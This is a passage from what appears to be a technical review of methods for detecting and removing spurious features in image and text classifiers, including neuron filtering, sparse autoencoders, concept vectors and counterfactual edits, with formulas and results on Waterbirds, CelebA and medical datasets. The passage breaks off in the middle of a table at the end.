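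| Landbird on land | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Deleting either neuron damages information about both the bird and the background. If we delete neuron 2, the waterbird on land and the landbird on water both have an activation of 1, so the classifier can't tell them apart. If we delete neuron 1, it can't tell the waterbird on water from the landbird on land.

But the sum of the two neurons' activations depends only on the bird, and the difference depends only on the background, so the background lies along the direction $(1, -1)$. To remove it, we subtract each representation's projection onto that direction, which replaces both activations with their average. Every waterbird then has the representation $(1.5, 1.5)$ and every landbird $(0.5, 0.5)$.

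We still have to find the direction, and one way is to subtract the average representation of the land images from that of the water images. If all four kinds of image are equally common, this gives exactly $(1, -1)$. But if the classes are equally large and 95 per cent of each has its usual background, it gives $(1.9, -0.1)$, because most of the water images also contain waterbirds. This is almost the direction of neuron 1 alone, and removing it would destroy most of the information about the bird. So even if we know the background of every image, we also have to correct for the imbalance.

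### How well neurons separate bird and background

Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) examined this problem in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*. They used three pretrained networks: a ResNet-50, a larger convolutional network called RegNetY, and DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without class labels. Keeping the networks fixed, they fitted linear classifiers to the networks' representations of the Waterbirds images. They knew the background of each training image and used a segmentation model to mark the bird's pixels.

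For every neuron, they estimated how much each pixel influenced its activation. They then scored neuron $j$ by comparing the average influence of bird pixels with that of background pixels:

$$s_j = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\sum_u m(u)\,|a_j(u)|}{\sum_u m(u)} - \frac{\sum_u (1-m(u))\,|a_j(u)|}{\sum_u (1-m(u))}\right].$$

Here $a_j(u)$ is the influence of pixel $u$, and $m(u)$ is 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere. A neuron with a low score depends mostly on the background.

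Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.2 to 67.7 per cent when Darbinyan and colleagues kept only the 100 highest-scoring of the ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons. Filtering also helped with RegNetY but reduced accuracy with DINOv2, where the neurons' scores varied less. The researchers conclude that DINOv2's neurons are probably neither purely spurious nor purely non-spurious.

They also tested whether the separation depended on the individual neurons. They applied a random rotation to each representation, which mixes the neurons but loses no information, and then scored and filtered the new coordinates the same way. For the ResNet-50 and RegNetY, filtering worked much worse after the rotation. With 300 rotated coordinates from the ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy was 55.8 per cent, below the result without filtering. So in these two networks, bird and background align with single neurons to some extent.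 In DINOv2, the rotation made much less difference.

Darbinyan and colleagues estimated what a linear classifier could achieve by fitting classifiers to the ResNet-50's representations of images with balanced backgrounds. These classifiers reached 82.9 per cent accuracy on the worst group. Filtering neurons had therefore gained only about a third of the possible improvement, even with masks for every bird.

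They closed most of the remaining gap with a linear autoencoder, which transforms the representation $z$ into three parts and then reconstructs it from them. One part, $z_y$, has to predict the bird, another, $z_c$, has to predict the background, and the last holds whatever else the reconstruction needs. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(\hat y, y) + \ell(\hat c, c) + 10\,\lVert \hat z - z\rVert + 50\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z_y, z_c),$$

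where $\hat y$ and $\hat c$ are the predictions of bird and background, $\hat z$ is the reconstruction, and HSIC measures the statistical dependence between the two parts. The researchers repeated images from the smaller groups until all four groups were equally common. Without this step, the last term would have penalised the autoencoder for keeping accurate information about both bird and background, since the two are correlated in the training set.

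A classifier that used only $z_y$ reached 78.7 per cent on the worst group, and reducing $z_y$ to its 20 main directions of variation raised this to 81.7 per cent. Because the encoder and the classifier are both linear, together they are equivalent to one set of weights on the original neurons. A linear transformation can therefore undo most of the ResNet-50's mixing of bird and background.

The autoencoder needs group labels, so it shows that useful directions exist but not how to find them without supervision. When Darbinyan and colleagues instead reduced the original representation to its 20 directions of highest variance, they did not isolate the bird. Worst-group accuracy fell to 51.3 per cent because those directions usually included spurious features. This hurts classification but helps a search for spurious features. Using neural PCA, Neuhaus and colleagues identified the leaves behind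 koalas and the twigs around indigo buntings as spurious features, though single neurons had revealed none for either class.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without using labels. It has a hidden layer with more units than the representation has neurons, and it learns to reconstruct each representation while keeping the hidden activations small. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on penultimate activations with the loss

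$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert \phi(x_i) - \hat\phi(x_i)\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{H} |h_{ij}|,$$

where $\hat\phi(x_i)$ is the reconstruction, $h_{ij}$ is the activation of hidden unit $j$ on image $i$, and $\lambda$ is 0.7. The second term pushes most hidden activations to zero, so each image has to be described by a few units.

In the two-neuron example, three hidden units would be enough. A waterbird unit could add 1 to both neurons, a water unit could add 1 to neuron 1, and a land unit could add 1 to neuron 2. If we set the water and land units to zero, every waterbird would have the representation $(1, 1)$ and every landbird $(0, 0)$.

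The loss doesn't guarantee this solution, though. Suppose each hidden unit's outgoing weight vector has length 1. Representing a waterbird on water with separate waterbird and water units then takes a total activation of $\sqrt2 + 1 \approx 2.41$. A single unit for "waterbird on water" needs only $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$, so its penalty is lower. Silencing that unit would remove the bird along with the water. The risk is probably greatest when the spurious correlation is strong, because the combination is then very common.

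After training the autoencoder, Ahsan and colleagues labelled each image in a small validation set by whether it contained the spurious feature. They calculated the correlation between these labels and each hidden unit, and set to zero the 1 per cent of units with the highest correlations. The autoencoder then reconstructed the representation for the original last layer, which they did not retrain.

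The table compares this method's worst-group accuracy with that of deep feature reweighting. One column shows results using 25 labelled images from each of only two groups in the same class, such as benign skin lesions with and without a coloured patch.

| Dataset and network | Original | Autoencoder, 25 per group | Autoencoder, one class only | Reweighting, 25 per group | Reweighting, 200 per group |
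|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 74.3% | 20.6% | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 83.3% | 81.8% | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% | 51.6% | 47.0% | 66.1% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% | 45.6% | 58.4% | 57.0% |

With a ResNet-50, the autoencoder did as well with 25 labels per group as reweighting did with 200. This is plausible because the autoencoder method uses labels only to rank the hidden units, whereas reweighting uses them to fit a new weight for every neuron. With AlexNet, an older network with far fewer layers, the advantage mostly disappeared, and on Waterbirds reweighting was clearly better.

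As the researchers silenced more hidden units, accuracy first rose sharply and then hardly changed until they had silenced more than 70 per cent of them. They interpret this plateau as a stable separation between shortcut and core features. The plateau also suggests that many hidden units have little effect on the classification, so a good result after silencing a large group is weak evidence of what any one unit represents.

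The method is weakly supervised rather than unsupervised, because someone has to know the spurious feature and label at least 50 images. Researchers who apply sparse autoencoders to language models often rely on labels too. The spurious correlation removal benchmark for these autoencoders selects features with a probe, a simple classifier trained on labels for the spurious attribute, so it tests whether an autoencoder has separated a known attribute, not whether it can reveal an unknown one. In an example described in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues used only class labels to find a feature that predicted whether a person or an AI system had written a text. The feature responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation, so the correlation may not hold for other texts. According to the same paper, finding correlations between concepts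 in text without any labels is relatively unexplored.

### Concept vectors and gradients

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, choose spurious directions using only class labels and the model's errors. They leave the network unchanged and work with held-out images. For each class, they collect the images that the network assigns to it, cut them into patches, and record the patches' activations in the last layer before the classifier. They then approximate the matrix of activations $A$ by a product of two smaller matrices:

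$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0}\ \tfrac12\,\lVert A - UW^\top\rVert_F^2 .$$

The columns of $W$ are the concept vectors, and the entries of $U$ measure how strongly each patch contains each concept. Neither matrix can have negative entries, so concepts can't cancel each other out, which often makes them easier to interpret. Vitry and colleagues used ten concepts per class for Waterbirds and CelebA.

To find the spurious concepts, they take an image that the network misclassified and change its activations $a$ in the direction that most reduces the loss:

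$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a \ell\big(h(a), y\big),$$

where $h$ is the rest of the network, $y$ is the true class and $d$ is the step size. They calculate which concepts are present before and after this step. For class $k$, a false negative is an image of the class that the network assigned elsewhere, and a false positive is an image of another class that the network assigned to $k$. The bias score of a concept is

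$$S = \tfrac12\big(E_{\text{FN}} + E_{\text{FP}}\big).$$

$E_{\text{FN}}$ is the share of false negatives in which the step adds the concept minus the share in which the step removes it. $E_{\text{FP}}$ is the share of false positives in which the step removes the concept minus the share in which the step adds it.

For the class "hummingbird", a bee at a feeder that the network labels a hummingbird is a false positive, and the step should remove the feeder concept. A hummingbird that the network missed because there was no feeder is a false negative, and the step should add the feeder concept. If the step adds the feeder in 70 per cent of the false negatives, removes it in 60 per cent of the false positives, and never does the reverse, the score is 0.65.

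The gradient itself doesn't distinguish core features from spurious ones. If the classifier has two classes and a linear last layer, the gradient is

$$\nabla_a \ell = (1-p_y)\,(w_{\text{other}} - w_y),$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class and $w_y$ and $w_{\text{other}}$ are the weights of the two classes. Its direction depends only on the weights and the true class, so the step pushes up every feature that favours the true class, including the core ones. A core feature should still get a low score, because it is usually present already in false negatives and absent from false positives, and the step then has nothing to add or remove. But if the network mostly misses hummingbirds whose plumage is hidden, the step would also add the plumage concept. The method therefore depends on the same kind of errors as NeuronTune, and Vitry and colleagues acknowledge that it works best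 when there are enough misclassified images.

They flagged concepts with a score above 0.55 and measured how well these matched the known spurious attributes using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for unrelated variables and 1 or −1 for a perfect match. The averages in the table ignore the sign and include only statistically significant correlations.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
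| Flagged concepts per model | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Average correlation, flagged concepts | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Average correlation, other concepts | 0.154 | 0.124 |
| Worst-group accuracy, original | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| Worst-group accuracy, flagged concepts suppressed | 63.8% | 53.8% |
| Worst-group accuracy, random concepts suppressed | 43.7% | 45.4% |

The Waterbirds results are fairly good evidence that the method detects spurious features. The patches that most activated the flagged concepts were mostly background, and an automatic image labeller described them with words such as "bamboo" for landbirds and "wave" for waterbirds. On CelebA, the flagged concepts matched gender only slightly better than the other concepts did. They seemed to respond to hair shape and length, which can act as a proxy for gender. Vitry and colleagues suspect that small patches can't capture an attribute spread over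 the whole face.

Suppressing the flagged concepts on CelebA improved worst-group accuracy by 10.4 points, but the results of suppressing random concepts varied by about 18 points, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to the choice of concepts.

The 0.55 threshold also depends more on supervision than the scores do, because Vitry and colleagues justified it by comparing scores with the known spurious attributes. In their tests on coloured digits, no concept in an unbiased model scored above 0.7. A concept could still score between 0.55 and 0.7, so the method may flag concepts in a model that has no spurious feature.

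### Comparing neurons with one another

Researchers can also look for suspicious neurons by comparing each neuron with the rest of the layer. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) is based on the idea that spurious features such as watermarks are often unlike anything else a network has to recognise, so a neuron that responds to them should be an outlier.

Their measure uses the images that activate each neuron most strongly. Let $\mu_j^i$ be the average activation of neuron $j$ on the images chosen for neuron $i$. Each pair of neurons has two vectors,

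$$r_{ij} = (\mu_i^i,\ \mu_j^i), \qquad r_{ji} = (\mu_i^j,\ \mu_j^j),$$

and the distance between the neurons is

$$d(i,j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{1-\cos(r_{ij}, r_{ji})}.$$

Suppose each of two neurons has an average activation of 4 on its own images and 3 on the other's. The vectors are $(4, 3)$ and $(3, 4)$, their cosine similarity is 0.96, and the distance is 0.14. If each neuron had an activation of 0 on the other's images, the distance would be 0.71. An outlier detection algorithm searches the table of distances for neurons that are far from the others.

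DORA can generate the images by optimisation instead of taking them from a dataset, so it doesn't need the training data or any labels. This helps when the available photographs lack the feature a neuron responds to. One neuron in a CLIP model responds to *Star Wars*, but ImageNet has no *Star Wars* pictures, so the ImageNet photographs that activate it most suggest that it detects something else.

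To test DORA, Bykov and colleagues trained a network on 200 classes of ordinary photographs and ten classes of handwritten digits, then tried to identify the ten digit outputs from the distances alone. Averaged over five outlier detection algorithms, the AUC was 0.90 with real images and 0.89 with generated ones, compared with 0.80 for ordinary correlations between activations. But the digits were legitimate classes in this task, so the test shows that DORA can find unusual neurons, not that those neurons are spurious. The researchers also found that some outliers in other networks had learned unique features relevant to the task. Conversely, DORA could miss neurons that respond to lakes or bird feeders, because lakes and bird feeders look much more like the rest of ImageNet than a watermark does.

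Function-semantic contrast analysis looks for outputs that behave alike although their classes have little in common. Bykov, Kopf and Höhne (2023), in *Finding Spurious Correlations with Function-Semantic Contrast Analysis*, measured how similarly two class outputs behave with the same distance as DORA. They measured the difference in meaning with WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Because the two distances have different scales, they converted both to percentiles and subtracted one from the other:

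$$\mathrm{fsc}(i,j) = \mathrm{rank}\big(d_{\text{meaning}}(i,j)\big) - \mathrm{rank}\big(d_{\text{behaviour}}(i,j)\big).$$

If the meanings of two classes are further apart than those of 90 per cent of all pairs, but their outputs are among the closest 1 per cent, the score is about 0.89.

The researchers tested the method on two ImageNet networks in which about 20 classes, such as "carton" and "broom", were known to respond to Chinese watermarks. In one network, these classes formed 210 of the 499,500 possible pairs. The researchers took the 2.5 per cent of pairs (about 12,500) whose outputs behaved most alike and ranked them by contrast score. The top 10,000 contained 52 of the watermark pairs, whereas 10,000 random pairs would contain about four. Most of this result comes from the similar behaviour of the outputs, not from the difference in meaning, because the top 10,000 includes most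 of the 12,500 selected pairs. The comparison of meanings did help somewhat, since the top 5,000 contained 38 of the watermark pairs.

The researchers then spent about three hours examining the 1,000 highest-scoring pairs in a DenseNet-161, a convolutional network. They attributed 32 per cent of the pairs to objects that often appear together, 12.3 per cent to shared backgrounds and 2.6 per cent to artefacts such as watermarks. Many of the others had a natural explanation, such as the black and white pattern shared by snow leopards and crossword puzzles.

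The researchers discovered a shortcut through one pair of outputs, "diaper" and "rocking chair", which behaved alike because many training images of rocking chairs show children. When they added a child to a picture of a rocking chair, the prediction shifted further towards "rocking chair".

WordNet partly replaces human judgement about which classes should have something in common, but a person still has to explain each pair. The method also depends on knowing what each neuron stands for. We know this for the output neurons, which correspond to classes, but not for neurons in the penultimate layer. The method would also probably overlook the background in Waterbirds, because both classes are birds and so are close in meaning.

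### Looking beyond the highest activations

DORA's distances depend on the images that activate a neuron most, and the people who labelled neurons for Singla and Feizi saw only five such images. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that relying on top images ignores features that activate a neuron moderately. They reduce the problem a little by dividing the dataset into blocks and taking the top image from each, which gives more varied images than taking the top ones overall.

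Images in the middle of the range can be more informative because the top images often contain both the core and spurious features. In the earlier hummingbird example, the bird at the feeder has the highest logit, and the bee at the feeder and the hummingbird alone rank below it. The two lower-ranked images each contain only one of the cues, so they help show what the classifier relies on.

O'Mahony and colleagues used this idea in a method called MID. For each class, they kept only the training images with a logit near zero, removed those with doubtful labels and clustered the penultimate representations of the rest. Images with logits just above zero tend to be members of the class that lack its usual spurious cue and that the network has memorised. Those with logits just below zero tend to belong to other classes but contain the cue.

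On CelebA, the researchers obtained three clusters. One contained people with hair between blond and brown, and another contained unusual images, such as badly lit photographs. The third contained blond people with features associated with men, such as short hair, which revealed that the network relied on gender. When the researchers clustered all the training images instead, they found no meaningful clusters reflecting the spurious pattern, because the majority groups obscured the few blond men.

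They then retrained the last layer on balanced data selected using the clusters. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8 to 85.5 per cent on CelebA and from 68.4 to 87.8 per cent on Waterbirds. This didn't require group labels, but a person looked at images from the clusters to decide what they had in common and increased the number of clusters until a pattern appeared.

O'Mahony and colleagues left the middle activation range of inner neurons to future work, so their results don't show how many more spurious features people would find if they also saw images that moderately activate a penultimate neuron.

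## How can a claimed detection be checked?

Neural PCA finds directions, NeuronTune finds neurons and GEORGE finds clusters, any of which may correspond to a spurious feature. Showing that one of them does requires separate evidence that the representation contains the feature, that the model uses it to predict the class, and that the feature doesn't define the class.

### Three claims

A researcher can show that the penultimate layer contains information about feeders by fitting a probe that predicts from the representation whether an image shows a feeder. The probe should work on new images and within a single class. If hummingbirds are at feeders more often than bees, a probe tested on both classes together could score well just by recognising the hummingbirds.

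A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the feature, since the last layer may give it no weight. The forum post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* reports a related difference between probes and fine-tuned text classifiers. It defines a feature's strength as a number that predicts what a classifier learns when the training data contain spurious correlations. For probes, strength was highly correlated with how much the feature changed the average activations, but the correlation was much weaker for fine-tuned classifiers, where training also adjusts the network.

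Evidence that the network uses a feature has to come from an intervention. The researcher changes the feature, keeps everything else as similar as possible, and checks whether the prediction changes.

No experiment on the model can establish the third claim. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) write that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes subject expertise. One of their examples is a hospital tag on a hand X-ray. The tag has no bearing on the patient's age, but a person has to know that from outside the data.

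### What each test can get wrong

| Test | What a positive result supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupting a region | the model needs something in the region | the corruption is unlike the training images, or the region includes part of the object |
| Showing real images with the feature but no class object | the feature is enough for the prediction | something else in the images causes it |
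| Setting an activation to zero | the model uses the neuron | the neuron responds to several features |
| Planting an artefact | the detector can find this artefact | natural features may be harder to find |
| Measuring worst-group accuracy after retraining | the whole procedure helps the worst group | the gain comes from the retraining, not the detection |

Singla and Feizi's noise test is an example of corrupting a region. Pahde and colleagues point out that an artefact in a medical image can overlap with the part that matters for the diagnosis. If a ruler lies across a skin lesion, masking the ruler also hides some of the lesion.

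The photographs in Spurious ImageNet are not artificially corrupted, but a photograph of a feeder also shows a garden, which may contribute to the prediction. Comparing the network's predictions on the photograph and on a copy with only the feeder edited out would give stronger evidence, provided the edit looks natural.

Setting an activation to zero can also give a false negative. In the invented example, the image of the bee at the feeder has a "hummingbird" logit of 3.12 and a "bee" logit of 2.5. The feeder contributes 3.0 of the "hummingbird" logit. Suppose six neurons share that contribution equally. Silencing any one of them lowers the "hummingbird" logit to 2.62, which is still above 2.5, so the prediction doesn't change. Someone who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, although together they cause the error.

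*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) applied the same kind of test to text classifiers. It identified attention heads (components that pass information between words) that focused on shortcuts and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole input. It then deactivated these heads to reduce the model's reliance on the shortcut. Because attention heads come before the last layer, the effect of deactivating one is harder to interpret than the effect of deactivating a penultimate neuron.

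### Accuracy after retraining

Worst-group accuracy is the most common test of these methods, but it can rise even when most of the flags are wrong. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports both worst-group accuracy and how often the flags were right.

Kumar trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds until it converged, blurred each training image, and flagged the image if the predicted class changed. The reasoning is that the network classifies most images by a shared rule, such as using the background, and memorises the exceptions, so blurring should change its predictions for the exceptions more often.

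Another possible explanation for the result is that the blur, which removed fine detail but preserved coarse structure and colour, hid the bird while leaving the background recognisable. In that case, the method would work less well if the spurious feature were a small tag, which the blur would remove.

The method flagged 462 images, including 169 of the minority-group images. It therefore found 70.4 per cent of that group's images, but 63.4 per cent of its flags were wrong. Kumar then retrained the network, sampling flagged and unflagged images equally often within each class. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3 to 80.8 per cent, compared with 85.8 per cent when the sampling used the true group labels.

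This is possible because the sampling raises the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2 per cent of the training set to about 13 per cent of the draws. The flagged waterbirds receive a quarter of the draws, and about 39 of them are on land, while about 37 are false alarms on water.

A method that silences the wrong neurons can still improve accuracy if it also retrains the last layer on better-balanced data. A fairer test is to repeat the retraining with randomly chosen neurons or samples and attribute only the difference in accuracy to detection.

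### Does the representation add anything?

Kumar's method finds many of the minority images in Waterbirds using only the images and the predicted classes, without access to the representation. We can't tell from the published results whether methods that use the representation do better.

| Method | Standard training | After correction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur test | 57.3% | 80.8% | 23.5 points |
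| GEORGE | 63.3% | 76.2% | 12.9 points |
| NeuronTune | 72.6% | 92.2% | 19.6 points |

NeuronTune has the highest final accuracy and the blur test has the largest gain, but neither figure ranks the methods fairly. A weaker baseline leaves more room for gains. NeuronTune used the balanced validation set, while Kumar used only the training set to find the images. Kumar's procedure reached 85.8 per cent even with true group labels, which is less than NeuronTune reached without them, so part of the difference in accuracy must come from the training or the data.

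A fair comparison would use the same network, data and retraining, and vary only the detection signal. Kumar did not compare the blur test with other published methods in this way, and acknowledges that the results come from one dataset, one run and one blur strength.

A researcher can trace a neuron in the penultimate layer to an image region and remove the neuron's contribution, whereas the blur test produces only a list of images. This helps explain and correct a model, but it doesn't show that the penultimate-layer representation is better for detection.

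### Signals that nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanation methods help people notice a shortcut they don't already suspect. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and created the shortcut by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of a single class.

They first checked that the models used these signals. For a signal $c$ and its associated class $j$, they took images without the signal that the model did not assign to $j$, added the signal, and measured how often the prediction changed to $j$:

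$$\text{spurious score} = \Pr\big[\hat y(x \text{ with } c) = j \,\big|\, \hat y(x) \neq j\big].$$

In one study, a model counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. The score is a good test of whether a model uses a signal, but the user has to know which signal to add.

The researchers then tested three types of explanation: heatmaps, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how much a class score depends on a concept the user has defined. Influence functions rank the training images that most affected a prediction.

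For the hospital tag, they compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. The table gives the visual similarity between the two. Values above 0.75 are high, and values from 0.2 to 0.4 are weak.

| Heatmap method | Hands, model uses tag | Hands, normal model | Dogs, model uses tag | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
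| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the heatmaps highlighted the tag almost as much when the model didn't use it as when it did, so a highlighted tag is very weak evidence that the model used it. All four methods also struggled to reveal the blurred background.

Someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. On these images, heatmaps from spurious and normal models had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except Guided Backprop. The heatmaps differed, but they couldn't highlight a tag that wasn't in the image, and a user seldom has a normal model to compare against.

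Researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a spurious signal.

| Explanation | Participants not told about signals | Participants told about signals |
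|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants clearly rejected the model only when they knew about possible signals and used TCAV.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more hopeful answer, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It introduces a score comparable across all types of explanation, whereas Adebayo and colleagues used different measures for different types. However, a user may not notice the signs of a shortcut in an explanation.

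Singla and Feizi's approach partly avoids this problem because nobody has to guess the feature in advance. Adebayo and colleagues did not test this approach, but the false alarms they found are still a reason to follow any heatmap with a separate test of whether the model uses the feature.

### Detection with very few counterexamples

In their reproducibility study of April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods on the same biased networks: deep feature reweighting, group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD. P-ClArC removes a spurious direction from the activations, and RR-ClArC penalises the network's sensitivity to that direction. CFKD edits images until the prediction changes, asks a teacher whether the true class has changed too, and adds the images whose true class has not changed to the training data. Bender had helped develop CFKD, so the comparison is not entirely independent.

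The five datasets were synthetic squares, two tasks based on CelebA, tissue samples from two hospitals, and microscope images of ovarian follicles. The researchers made two versions of each dataset except the follicles, with 1,000 images per version. The smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images.

SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps to estimate group labels, was the only detector in the study. The table shows how well it identified the smallest groups. "Correct" means the share of the images SpRAy placed in a group that belonged there. Where a cell has two figures, each is for a different small group.

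| Dataset | Spurious feature | True group size | Size according to SpRAy | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, both classes biased | background brightness | 10, 10 | 10, 11 | 100%, 82% |
| Squares, one class biased | background brightness | 10 | 9 | 100% |
| Smiling faces, both classes biased | watermark opacity | 10, 10 | 30, 12 | 20%, 58% |
| Tissue, one class biased | colour from hospital | 10 | 11 | 82% |
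| Follicles | follicle size | 125, 114 | 92, 145 | 76%, 63% |

SpRAy gave reliable labels only for the squares. It gave no usable labels for hair colour, where gender was the spurious feature, or for the smiling faces when one class was biased. For the tissue samples with both classes biased, it gave labels for only one class.

Even the successful results required a lot of human work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender inspected plots and marked the clusters by hand. They already knew what the spurious feature was, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce all of their results.

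When a benchmark labels only one spurious feature, detecting any other counts as an error. SpRAy's errors included grouping the hair images by background colour and some of the tissue samples by a black bar across the image. Both features may be real shortcuts, but the researchers had no labels with which to check them.

When the methods that need group labels were given the true ones, CFKD still had the highest average accuracy over the groups in six of the nine settings. CFKD doesn't need group labels, but it had substantial supervision from a teacher network, which was trained on balanced data and stood in for a human expert.

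Less accurate labels sometimes gave better results. On the follicles, P-ClArC raised average accuracy across groups from 72.5 to 78.3 per cent with SpRAy's labels, but only to 76.6 per cent with the true labels. Delzer and Bender attribute this to unreliable model selection on the small validation set. Different settings would have given 81.1 per cent with the true labels.

The study's results also support checking other layers besides the penultimate one. On the squares, SpRAy separated bright and dark backgrounds better at an intermediate layer than at the penultimate layer. For the faces, tissue and follicles, it usually worked best at the penultimate layer or a neighbouring one. Simple features such as brightness may be easier to separate earlier in the network.

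### Skin and X-ray images

Pahde and colleagues studied artefacts in four medical tasks: detecting melanoma, finding abnormalities in the digestive tract, recognising an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray, and predicting heart disease from electrical recordings. Some artefacts were already in the data and others were planted. Those in the skin images included rulers and plasters, which resemble the coloured patches in ISIC.

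Their procedure starts with a few images that people have identified as containing the artefact. It fits a direction $h$ in the activations of a chosen layer and calculates a bias score for every other image:

$$s_{\text{bias}}(x) = h^\top a(x),$$

where $a(x)$ is the vector of activations. People inspect the images with the highest scores, correct the labels and refit the direction. The procedure can then produce a heatmap for the direction and use it to mark the artefact, such as a ruler or a pacemaker, in each image.

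A high bias score shows that an image resembles the known examples along this direction. This is evidence that the spurious feature is present in the image, not that the network uses it. Replacing activations with relevance scores adds some information about whether the network uses the feature.

Pahde and colleagues report identifying and mitigating artefacts in all four datasets, with two types of convolutional network and a vision transformer. This is evidence that the approach extends beyond birds and celebrity faces. But they note that methods for finding directions without labels still require manual inspection and may find no direction that matches the artefact.

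Medical data also make it harder to decide what is spurious. A dermatologist's pen mark has a medical meaning, because someone considered the lesion worth marking, but it doesn't make the lesion malignant. Other artefacts, such as a slight colour shift from a scanner, have no location that a heatmap could highlight. The model may also represent the colours of a lesion together with the patient's skin tone, so removing one could damage the other.

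### Editing a feature out of a text

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests separately whether a feature is correlated with a label and whether a text classifier uses it, without inspecting the classifier's representation. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that aren't logically necessary for the task. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text, for example by checking whether a sentence contains "never".

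The method runs these programs on 5,000 training examples and keeps patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. For each pattern, it then checks the classifier's predictions on texts that contain the pattern but have a different label. If the classifier predicts the associated label unusually often on these texts, the method runs a causal test on the pattern.

For this test, GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. If $x'$ is the edited version of $x$ and $p_k$ is the classifier's probability for the associated label, the effect is

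$$\Delta p = p_k(x') - p_k(x).$$

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier uses the pattern if the average is significantly negative and the drop exceeds a small threshold.

Ten patterns in MultiNLI were associated with a label. BERT, a widely used text network, relied on nine of them, while RoBERTa, a later version with stronger pretraining, relied on six. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It increased the odds of a contradiction about tenfold in the data, but the test did not show that either network used it.

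The edits can't hold everything else constant. When a text contained several of the patterns, the language model removed them together, so $\Delta p$ may overstate the effect of any one of them. All ten patterns passed this test on CivilComments, but one failed on BERT when the edits removed only that pattern. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

The method also tested 13 words or phrases in film reviews and found that the classifier used none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because a sentiment classifier should recognise words of praise or criticism. But the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so they could replace one word of praise with another. The result suggests that the classifier didn't depend on those particular words, but it may still have used words of praise in general.

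Ravuru and Srivastava also compared their patterns with the ten single words most strongly associated with toxicity in CivilComments. All ten were insults, which are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic. The table gives BERT's worst-group accuracy after the researchers used each list to correct it. The second correction method, product of experts, trains the classifier together with a small model given only the listed features, so the classifier learns to rely on other evidence.

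| Features used for correction | Deep feature reweighting | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| Ten insults | 64.8% | 69.3% |
| Ravuru and Srivastava's patterns | 71.8% | 66.0% |

Accuracy rose even with the list of insults, and the better list depended on the correction method.

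## Can detection be fully unsupervised?

Water is spurious for a team that wants to classify birds and core for a team that wants to classify habitats. Suppose both teams train the same network in the same way on a dataset that contains only waterbirds on water, labeled 1, and landbirds on land, labeled 0. They get the same activations, so a detector that receives only the images, the labels and the network has to return the same result for both teams, and it will be wrong for one of them.

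A correctly labelled image of a waterbird on land would show whether the label follows the bird or the background. But real labels contain errors, and many cues are only partly reliable. The data may then contain exceptions to every cue, and it's no longer obvious which exceptions matter.

### Two explanations of the same data

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1 in red or green. The shape matches the label in 75 per cent of the images and the colour in 85 per cent. The images come from two environments, or conditions of data collection (two hospitals, for example), but nobody recorded which image came from which. Each cell in the table gives the match rate in each environment, and both rows fit the overall figures.

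| | Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label |
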